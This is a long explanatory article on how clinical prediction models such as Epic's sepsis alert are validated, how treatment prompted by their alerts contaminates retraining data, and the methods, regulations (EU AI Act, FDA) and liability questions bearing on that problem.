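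Wong and colleagues published one of the early outside validations of Epic's sepsis model in 2021 and found that it ranked patients poorly and was badly calibrated. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outsiders: Epic had tested the model against labels that did not come from clinical criteria, the model did not transfer well between hospitals, and its inputs included antibiotics.

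A model that uses antibiotic orders as an input can appear to predict sepsis when it is really detecting a doctor's suspicion of it. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9 a.m. and orders antibiotics and a blood culture. The model recalculates its score at 9.15, with the antibiotics now among its inputs, and raises an alert. At noon the patient's organ function has worsened enough to meet the research definition of sepsis. The alert counts as a prediction made 2 hours and 45 minutes in advance, even though it gave the doctor no new information.

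In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much this mattered for the first version. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), they used records of 77,000 adults at University of Michigan Health, and the model looked accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Its AUROC fell as the researchers removed later predictions.

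| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Only those before clinicians had recognised sepsis | 0.47 |

The last figure is no better than chance. The test is fair to a useful model because an alert that makes a doctor suspect sepsis comes before the suspicion and still counts. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected some of the model's inputs unintentionally encoded clinicians' own suspicions.

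In reply, an Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* pointed out that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published findings that it improved patients' outcomes. This is a reasonable point, since outcomes matter more than an AUROC, and even a weak alert might help if it makes a team look at patients more often. But better outcomes elsewhere might come from the new workflow, so they would not show that the model had recognised sepsis before doctors did.

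### What has changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method, gradient-boosted trees, and that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues attribute that figure to a video meeting with two Epic employees.

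The new version seems much better. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, it still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. So the timing problem that Kamran and colleagues found has largely disappeared, at least at these sites.

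At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using their scores. These excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The second version was also live during the study, so its alerts could have influenced the labels. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, and that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They suggest the effect was small because the sepsis rate did not change significantly after the switch and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

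Neither reason rules out bias in the comparison of the two versions. Suppose alerts from either version create 50 extra sepsis labels a month. Those labels go to patients flagged by the first version before the switch and to patients flagged by the second afterwards. The total stays the same, but during the study all 50 count in favour of the second version, because the first runs silently in the background and its flags create no extra labels.

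*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying 31,951 hospitalisations in three Massachusetts hospitals while the second version ran silently, so its scores could not affect what doctors ordered. The AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the live study, even though these hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. Altered labels therefore probably do not fully explain the live results, although differences between the hospitals could hide a modest effect.

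The same preprint shows how much a reported AUROC can depend on how researchers count the scores. The AUROC of 0.86 uses one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alerts don't count. For the others, it is the highest score of the whole stay, but half of them left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked each hourly score against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

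Wong and colleagues also analyzed individual predictions and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 over the next four hours, so the method of counting does not always make such a large difference. Their hospitals had adjusted the model, which may explain part of the gap.

Whether an alert counts as early also depends on how sepsis onset is defined. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the research definition. At two of the four health systems in the live study, the model's correct alerts typically came 1.9 and 4.2 hours before patients met that definition, so many would have been late by the survey's standard. They still came a median of 1.4 and 3.2 hours before doctors at those hospitals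 ordered a relevant test or treatment. Clinicians may well suspect sepsis earlier when reading a written case than they would on a busy ward.

Finally, doctors may never see some of the scores that go into an AUROC. Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it goes off, to spare staff repeated warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which mutes the one that would have come at the right time.

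## Ways to measure and limit the loop

Ordinary patient records do not show what would have happened if nobody had seen the model's output. A hospital can find out by withholding the output from some patients' doctors, or it can estimate the answer from detailed treatment records. It can also change how clinicians use the model so that fewer of its errors reach the records.

### Hold-out sets

A hold-out set is a group of patients whose doctors deliberately do not get the score. These patients can still have all the usual tests and treatments. Liley and colleagues propose keeping such a group while each version of the model is in use and fitting the next version only to that group's records. Nobody has acted on a score for these patients, so the new version estimates risk under ordinary care, as the first one did. In the earlier example, where retrained scores swung between 40% and 0%, a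 hold-out set would keep them at 40%.

The hospital can use the same held-out patients to test whether the score does any good. The software hides these patients' scores but still calculates them, so the hospital knows whom it would have flagged. Suppose again that flagged patients have a 30% risk of septic shock without the alert and a 22.5% risk with it. The hospital could estimate that difference by comparing flagged patients whose alerts were shown with held-out patients who would have been flagged.

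| Flagged patients | Held out | Expected cases, held out | Expected cases, the rest | Difference in risk (95% confidence interval) | Extra cases caused by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 | about 203 of 900 | 7.5 points (−2 to 17) | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 2,025 of 9,000 | 7.5 points (4.5 to 10.5) | 75 |

If the hospital held out 100 patients, it would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. If it held out 1,000, it almost certainly would, but about 75 people would go into shock who would have avoided it if their doctors had seen the alert. A hospital that only wanted to know whether the alert works could hold out 320 of 3,200 patients, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference and result in 24 extra cases of shock.

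Retraining takes more data than this comparison does. A hundred held-out patients include about 30 cases of shock, too few to fit a model with dozens of inputs. The hospital would also have to hold out some patients with low scores, because the next version has to be trained on them too.

The method assumes that held-out patients get the care they would have had if the score did not exist. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, point out that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply what they learn to patients without one. The comparison would then understate the score's benefit. It would overstate the benefit if doctors have come to depend on the score and do worse without it. Other models also still affect the care of held-out patients, so a patient whose sepsis score is hidden may avoid shock because of a kidney alert.

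### How many patients to hold out

If the hold-out set is too small, the next version will be inaccurate for everyone. If it is too large, many patients go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, and k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score. The average cost for a patient with a score, k₂(n), falls as n grows because the model has more data to learn from. Each extra patient held out reduces k₂ by less than the one before, so at some point holding out another raises the total cost.

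They illustrate this with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. A score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, the best hold-out set was 10,271 of 400,000 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same, 8,172 with the smaller set and 8,164 with the larger, so a hospital would not need to find the exact optimum. If in doubt, a larger set is safer, because the expected number of cases can rise faster below the optimum than above it.

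These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. Their calculation also appears to leave women who take aspirin with 37% of their original risk, although the figure in the research they cite is 63%.

The best size for a hold-out set grows more slowly than the patient population. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the hold-out set, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients require a hold-out set only twice as large. Hold-out sets therefore suit national scores better than models that a single hospital builds for itself.

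With this method, more frequent updates leave more patients without a score. Jenkins and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor and update models continually to keep up with changes in patients and care, but each update needs recent patients who had no score. By the square-root rule, updating ASPRE every year would require about 4,600 women without scores each time, or 23,000 over five years instead of about 10,000.

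Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared hold-out sets with never updating and with retraining on altered data. They measured each strategy's excess harm, beyond what would occur with a perfect score. They proved that in large populations this excess grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N, under the other two strategies, but can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) with hold-out sets. At that rate, 1,000 times as many patients would mean about 100 times the excess harm, instead of at least 1,000 times. The proof assumes that patients' true risks keep changing and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. It applies to very large populations, so it doesn't show whether a hold-out set is worth having at a small hospital.

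### Whether it is ethical to withhold a score

The main argument for hold-out sets is that the alternatives also harm patients. A hospital that never updates its model will eventually give everyone outdated scores, and one that retrains on altered data may underestimate risk in the patients who most need help. A hold-out set confines most of the harm to a small group.

The main argument against hold-out sets is that a doctor's duty is to the patient being treated. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* explains why the usual defence of randomised trials does not apply. In a trial, doctors may leave treatment to chance because they do not know which option is better. A hold-out set makes sense only if the score is useful, so the patients in it miss out on that benefit for the sake of others, and they may not know it.

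Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, and a model trained on them might be less accurate for everyone else. A hospital system could instead withhold the score from a few randomly chosen clinics or districts. All patients in one place would then get the same care, but its quality would depend on where they lived.

The paper argues that a hold-out set may be defensible for SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, because the danger is rarely immediate and GPs have much other information to go on. It argues against one for Epic's sepsis model, because sepsis can kill quickly and hospital patients may be too ill to consent. Awkwardly, withholding a score does the most harm in the same situations where an inaccurate score does.

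The results of Kamran and colleagues make it doubtful that the first version of Epic's alerts helps patients, and the case against withholding the alerts assumes that they do. If nobody knows whether an alert helps, withholding it from a random half of patients is an ordinary clinical trial. The objection is much stronger once a trial has shown that the alert saves lives.

### Silent running and randomised deployment

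Withholding a score is easiest before launch, when no patient is used to having one. Stanford used silent running for its 12 blood-test models, which means the models made predictions that nobody saw. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to launch on results from this period. Silent running can also expose mistakes in how developers chose their historical patients, such as excluding people because of something doctors learnt only after the time of the prediction.

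Silent running requires little besides a delay, but it cannot show how clinicians will respond. To learn that, the hospital has to let some of them see the output. A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns wards, hospitals or teams to get the model or go without it. This makes doctors less likely to apply what they learn from the score to patients without one. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the model, but in random order. Researchers used this design to introduce a score for emergency admissions in Welsh primary care.

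Cluster trials need more patients than trials that randomise individuals, because people on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02 between their outcomes, a cluster trial needs about twice as many. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may need recalibrating and testing again.

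Another option is to randomise which patients' results the software displays. In the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial, which did this, showing doctors the AI result raised the share of high-risk patients with a new diagnosis by 4.1 percentage points. That difference directly measures how much the display changed the records.

Even the group without AI results would be an imperfect source of labels for retraining, because doctors would scan only some of those patients. Randomised display removes the model's influence on who gets scanned, but not the influence of doctors' existing habits. To correct for those habits too, a hospital would have to scan a random sample of patients regardless of their score or symptoms.

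Corbin and colleagues built randomised display into Stanford's DEPLOYR software, although they report only a silent trial. They also mention regression discontinuity, a design that does not require withholding alerts. Suppose an alert goes off when a patient's predicted risk of shock reaches 50%. Patients at 49% and 51% are almost equally ill, but only those at 51% trigger the alert. If 48% of patients just below the line go into shock and 40% of those just above it do, the alert probably prevents about 8 cases per 100 patients near the line. The hospital needs many patients with scores close to 50%, and doctors must not be able to see the scores below it. The result may not apply to patients whose predicted risk is 90%.

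### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Prediction under intervention is meant to solve the problem within the model by estimating a patient's risk both with and without treatment. For example, the model might estimate a 30% risk of septic shock without early treatment and 15% with it. The untreated risk does not fall just because doctors treat more people, so a successful alert should not make this estimate look wrong. Both figures would also help doctors decide, for example, who should get ECMO.

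Balcarcel and colleagues say that data from randomised trials are best for building these models. Developers can also use ordinary records if they adjust for why some patients received treatment and others did not. One way is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to untreated patients if doctors usually treat similar patients.

Of 12 hypothetical patients with suspected sepsis, eight have high blood levels of lactate, which often rises in severe illness. Doctors treat six of those eight and none of the four with normal lactate. A patient's weight is one divided by their chance of going untreated.

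| Untreated patients | Cases of shock | Chance of going untreated | Weight | Patients represented | Cases represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with high lactate | 1 | 2 in 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 with normal lactate | 0 | 4 in 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All 6 | 1 (17%) | | | 12 | 4 (33%) |

A simple count of untreated patients gives a risk of 17%, which is too low because doctors left mostly healthier people untreated. After weighting, the estimated risk if nobody had received treatment is 33%. G-computation also gives 33%. It applies the rates seen in untreated patients to everyone, 50% for the eight higher-risk patients and 0% for the four lower-risk patients.

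The result depends heavily on the two untreated patients with high lactate. If neither had gone into shock, the estimate would have been 0%, and if both had, it would have been 67%. The records also cannot show whether treatment helps people with normal lactate, because none of them received it. Data from more patients might solve both problems.

A larger sample would not fix unmeasured confounding, which occurs when doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record. Suppose they treated the six patients who looked pale and confused, but nobody recorded these signs. If five of those six would have gone into shock without treatment, the true untreated risk was 6 in 12, or 50%, but the method still gives 33%.

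Randomised display avoids this problem because the hospital knows the chance of each patient's score being hidden. If it hides 10% of scores at random, each patient with a hidden score gets a weight of 10, and no one has to guess the doctors' reasoning. Corbin and colleagues suggest combining randomisation and weighting in this way to recover a model's true performance.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that causal models can replace hold-out sets, because it is hard to tell how far a score influenced a decision even when the decision is on record. This objection is strong for a score like SPARRA, where the response may be closer follow-up that nobody records in detail. It is weaker when the response is a drug with a recorded dose and time, since the model needs a record that the patient received the drug but not of whether a score was the reason.

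Liley and colleagues suggest two other approaches. One is to specify exactly how doctors must respond to each score, so that analysts can account for the response, but this takes away much of the doctors' discretion. The other is to keep using the old score alongside each new one. In the earlier example with k = 1, the first version gives a risk of 40% and the doctor's response lowers it to 24%. The second version's score of 24% is then correct for a patient whose doctor has already responded to the first, and a further response would lower the risk to about 18%. However, each version adds another round of treatment, and in some of their calculations the scores behaved chaotically. This proposal appeared only in the preprint and was not peer reviewed.

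### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A hospital may not know whether a feedback loop is likely in the first place. *Actions Have Consequences*, published in July 2026, proposes a test that developers can run while they are still collecting data, before they have a model. It works in three steps:

1. For each case, a virtual coin toss decides whether the prediction is "yes" or "no", whatever the person's characteristics.
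2. The researchers wait and record the outcome.
3. They compare how often the outcome occurred after each prediction. If a statistical test finds a significant difference, the predictions influenced the outcomes.

The coin toss is necessary because a real model gives "yes" to people already at higher risk, whose outcomes would differ from the others' even if nobody acted on the predictions.

The paper estimates the minimum number of cases for each prediction as:

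N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the outcome rates after "no" and "yes", and 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 30% and 22.5%, N is about 265. With that many cases, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 540 cases per group. For rates of 30% and 29%, the formula gives an N of about 16,000. The paper uses the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

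The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on six public datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on diabetes, to which they had added artificial effects. They also used records from a Japanese online fashion shop that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position significantly affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time.

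The shop data show that the test can run on real records, but not that its result was right, because nobody knows the true answer there. The test can also miss predictions that help some people and harm others, because the effects may cancel out in the average. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. In medicine, random predictions would also give doctors false warnings and false reassurance. Randomising whether doctors see a genuine prediction would be much safer, and the same formula would give a rough idea of the sample size needed.

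### Records of scores and generated text

Most of these methods depend on a log that follows each score from the software to the patient's care.

| What the hospital records | What it can then do |
|---|---|
| The score, its time, its inputs and the model version | Check exactly what the model predicted |
| Whether the software displayed the score, and to whom | Find patients whose care the score could not have changed |
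| Whether the clinician opened it and how they responded | Measure how often staff follow it |
| Later tests and treatments, with times | Estimate risk with and without treatment |
| Any random decision to hide the score | Compare similar patients with and without it |

A log of whether clinicians follow a model's recommendations would help a hospital interpret an apparent decline in the model's performance. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts kidney injury and recommends treatment. If clinicians usually follow the recommendations and the model then seems to overestimate risk, it may be preventing injuries and be worth using more widely. If they rarely follow them, the model has probably become less accurate for some other reason.

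This information is easy to store, but asking doctors to explain each decision takes up their time. Even a complete log does not replace a hold-out set, because the untreated patients in the log are still a selected group.

Generated text needs a record of its origin. An AI scribe could mark each sentence as generated, edited by the doctor or typed from scratch, and the hospital could keep the original draft with the signed note. The marks would have to stay with the text when a doctor copies a paragraph into a later note or a researcher exports the data. Developers could then limit how much generated text they train on, or select it as He and colleagues did.

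Excluding every generated sentence would create a new distortion. If a doctor accepts the routine parts of a draft and rewrites only the mistakes, the remaining text will be mostly corrections and unusual details. Tags also cannot reveal a symptom that the draft left out, because there is no sentence to tag. A hospital could address both problems by having doctors write a random share of notes without a draft, to serve as a hold-out set for text. Doctors would lose the time that the scribe was supposed to save on those notes.

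### Changing how clinicians use the output

The methods above measure the model's influence or correct for it. Hospitals can also try to make clinicians better at catching its errors. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. Telling clinicians to "check the output" is therefore unlikely to be enough.

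A more practical rule is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should reduce deference, since people in earlier research relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation first. It also gives the hospital labels that the AI has not influenced. Based on the British breast-screening study, these labels should include more of the cancers the software misses.

Reading first takes extra time and may give up some of the benefit of early suggestions. Readers who know that the AI will check their work may also search less carefully, as they did in the mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The rule also does not suit every tool, since an endoscopist cannot finish inspecting the bowel before the software starts to mark polyps on the live video.

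Doctors who use ambient scribes could write a two-line summary before opening the draft. AHRQ suggests that these doctors may remember less about their patients, because people retain information better when they produce it themselves. Writing a summary might help them notice what the draft has left out, though this is a guess from general psychology.

The trial of behavioural nudges gives some direct support for showing accuracy warnings beside the AI's advice. It used written cases, so it does not show whether doctors would still notice the warnings after months of seeing them daily.

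Hospitals could also plant wrong suggestions to see whether clinicians catch them. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and one in 200 comes with a planted error. If the radiologist accepts 10 of the 25 errors, the acceptance rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 60%. A year of testing would reveal only large differences between individuals. The software would have to correct each planted error before anyone acted on it, and the hospital would have to keep the errors out of its training data. Testing on old images with known diagnoses would be safer, but readers might be more careful if they knew they were being tested.

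The experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues did not test whether regular exposure to planted errors makes clinicians more careful. Such exposure could instead make them reject good advice.

Regular sessions without AI are the most obvious protection against deskilling, but the colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence. Endoscopists in both Poland and Japan did some colonoscopies without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice, so they cannot show how much is enough.

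Unaided sessions can also harm patients. At the detection rates in the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists working without the software would find a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies. The experienced endoscopists gained nothing measurable from the software, so switching it off for them occasionally would do patients little harm and would let the hospital see how well they work alone.

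## What regulators require and who must do the monitoring

In the earlier septic shock example, doctors' responses to the alert lowered the risk in the records from a correct 30% to 22.5%, and a version retrained on those records would learn the lower figure. A rule on medical AI helps with this problem only if following it would lead someone to notice that the first version had influenced the records.

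### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) mentions feedback loops directly. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based medical devices that an outside body must assess under device law. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or institution that develops a system and supplies it under its own name.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale or into use. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the input for later operations, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

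The feedback-loop clause in Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act may not cover a locked model that the vendor retrains every year. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the clause as addressing systems that learn online, or continuously. Providers of other systems may still have to deal with feedback loops under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate and consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Article 15(4) could also be read more broadly, since the Act sets no minimum frequency for learning and each yearly version can learn from the effects of earlier ones. But if the narrow reading is right, the clause applies to very few hospital models, because health care rarely uses continuous learning. The simulations in which retraining did the most damage all updated the model in batches.

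The wording causes two more difficulties. First, the septic shock alert changes the records because its warnings are correct, not because they are biased. Second, the Act defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces an output, such as a patient's vital signs, but the alert changes the label. A court might well read the clause more broadly, since a system that continues to learn must have data to learn from.

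Article 10 is more useful for a locked model because it covers the training data of any high-risk system, whether or not it keeps learning. Providers must examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also address where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. A vendor that wrote down the assumption "no shock means low risk" would have good reason to ask how many patients without shock had been treated because of an alert.

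This provision is the one in the Act most likely to expose a contaminated retraining set, but a vendor could follow it carefully and still miss the problem. Article 10 also requires data to be as complete and free of errors as possible, and the septic shock records would pass that check because every patient labelled "no shock" really did avoid shock.

An outside assessor may not look at the new data either. A retrained version needs a fresh assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the provider planned in the first assessment. The assessor may therefore approve the retraining method before the model has influenced any records. Certificates for medical devices under the Act last at most five years, so a vendor that retrains annually could issue several versions before the next full review.

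### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

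Awareness is a weak standard, since training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often clinicians accept wrong outputs, and a hospital could comply without learning anything about its retraining data. An override button might incidentally help if the software records each use.

A separate duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the EU weakened it in July 2026. Vendors and hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

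### When the EU duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028. The stated reason for delaying the high-risk rules was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, not only the copies already sold, so a hospital that buys an existing product in 2029 also gets an exempt system. The regulation's preamble does not specify whether retraining counts as a design change. A vendor could launch an alert in 2027, refit it every year with the same inputs and type of model, and argue that the design has never changed. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030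 even if their design has not changed. This deadline may apply to many systems in public hospitals, depending on which hospitals count as public authorities.

The European Commission could also reduce these duties before they take effect. The amendment allows it to limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where device law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers. It would need to find an equivalent in device law before setting aside the clause on feedback loops. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI.

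### Change plans and exemptions in the United States

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

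Balcarcel and colleagues object that device regulation traditionally assumes a fixed product. Change plans partly address this by letting a manufacturer retrain a model, but a plan's test data determine whether it would reveal a feedback loop. Suppose the plan for the septic shock alert requires each new version to be at least as well calibrated as the old one on the latest year's patients. The old version predicts 30% for the flagged group, and the new one predicts 22.5%, which matches the latest records. The new version passes, and the old one seems to have been wrong. If the plan required testing on a hold-out set instead, the new version would fail and the old one would appear correct.

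The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the US legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with patient-specific or other medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that marks polyps or reads electrocardiograms therefore remains a device, while a tool that lists treatment options from a published guideline, with reasons, can be exempt. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes is also generally outside device regulation, even though its text may later help to train a device.

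Automation bias affects where the FDA draws this line. In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the agency cited it as a reason for caution about software that offers a single answer or supports urgent decisions, when a clinician has little time to consider alternatives. Under the more permissive revision of January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

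The FDA exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the software's reasoning, but many clinicians in the experiments followed wrong advice they could have rejected. Exempt software has no FDA change plan or device monitoring, so complying with the exemption would provide no information about retraining data.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered data sources, signs of declining performance, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians interact with the devices. These are the right subjects for detecting a feedback loop, but the request was not a draft rule and imposed no duties on vendors or hospitals.

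### Who has the data

To find a contaminated retraining set, someone has to link each score to the treatment that followed and to the version of the model trained on the result. The vendor usually holds some of this information and the hospital holds the rest.

| | Main duties under the EU Act | Information it usually has | Information it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Check training data, monitor the product after sale, report problems | Formula, training data, version history | Who saw each score and what they did next |
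| Hospital | Follow the instructions, arrange oversight, monitor use, report risks | Patient records, treatments and their times | Formula and training data |
| Clinician | Carry out the oversight the hospital assigns | Reasons for each decision | Results across many patients |

The European Union requires hospitals to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and to inform the vendor where relevant. The vendor's instructions will therefore largely determine what a hospital looks for. If the vendor asks only for the number of alerts and the AUROC, the hospital can comply without recording who acted on a score.

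The Act also requires high-risk systems to generate logs automatically. Vendors and hospitals must keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months may be too short for yearly retraining. If a vendor retrains in January on the previous year's records and the hospital keeps logs for only six months, the logs from January to June will be gone. For some biometric identification systems, the logs must identify the people who verified the results. The Act does not explicitly require this for medical devices, although recording which staff saw a score would be just as useful.

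The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which it must publish by 2 September 2027, could fill some of these gaps. It must include a template that vendors may choose to use. If the template included separate outcomes for patients whose scores were shown and patients whose scores were hidden, it would do more to expose a feedback loop than Article 15(4) does on the narrow reading.

A hospital that retrains a purchased model may take on the vendor's duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original vendor must supply the information and technical help the new provider needs. The hospital would then have both the data and the responsibility for the model. This could also discourage small hospitals from adjusting models to their own patients.

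Published studies may not supply the missing information. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its performance. They want regulators to require continuous auditing and periodic recalibration. Auditing would help if it included treatments, but compulsory recalibration could force the vendor of the septic shock alert to lower a correct score.

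### Who is liable when the output is wrong

AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output. This arrangement is supposed to combine the software's speed with human judgement, but hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians' time, and clinicians can save that time only by checking the output less carefully.

The law may still hold clinicians responsible for what they miss. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians could absorb legal liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. Lawton, who is head of clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares in the paper that he could be in this position himself. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional to take the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it.

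Their argument concerns the law in England and Wales, where an injured patient has practical reasons to sue the doctor instead of the software company. A product liability claim requires the patient to identify and prove a defect, which is expensive when nobody can easily explain how the model works. Software supplied without hardware also does not seem to count as a product under the relevant statute, which dates from 1987. Courts judge a defect by the state of the product at the time of supply and disregard later updates and learning, so the rule fits retrained models especially poorly.

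A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The patient has to show that the doctor was at fault, and the employer then normally pays because it is liable for its employees' negligence. The doctor can try to recover a share from the software company, although the company's contract may rule this out. The EU has since extended its own product liability law to cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

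Feedback loops strengthen the argument that this is unfair. A doctor who sees a retrained model's score of 24% instead of the original 40% cannot tell that it is lower because colleagues treated earlier patients well. If the doctor waits and the patient deteriorates, the record shows the decision to wait and an apparently moderate score. Fear of liability could also feed the loop, because doctors who worry about ignoring a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics to protect themselves, and those orders can produce more sepsis labels.

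There is still a good case for keeping responsibility with the clinician. The clinician can examine the patient, knows what the patient wants, and is often the only person who can stop a wrong recommendation before it does harm. A clinician who bears no responsibility for the result has less reason to check the model's recommendation, which could make automation bias worse. Patients also benefit from having a defendant they can identify and an employer who can pay, especially when the alternative is a dispute between several companies over a model's training data.

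Lawton and colleagues accept part of this. They think clinicians can reasonably take on liability for decisions they understand and control, and suggest changing the software to make that more likely. Instead of recommending insulin, for example, a diabetes tool could show the expected blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment for the doctor and patient to discuss. The manufacturer would remain liable for defective information under a reformed product liability law.

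This division seems better than making the clinician responsible for everything, but it works only if the information is reliable. A forecast for each treatment can also come from contaminated records, and a doctor cannot detect that during a consultation. The vendor and the hospital could detect it by combining their data, so it makes sense to legally require them to check for it.
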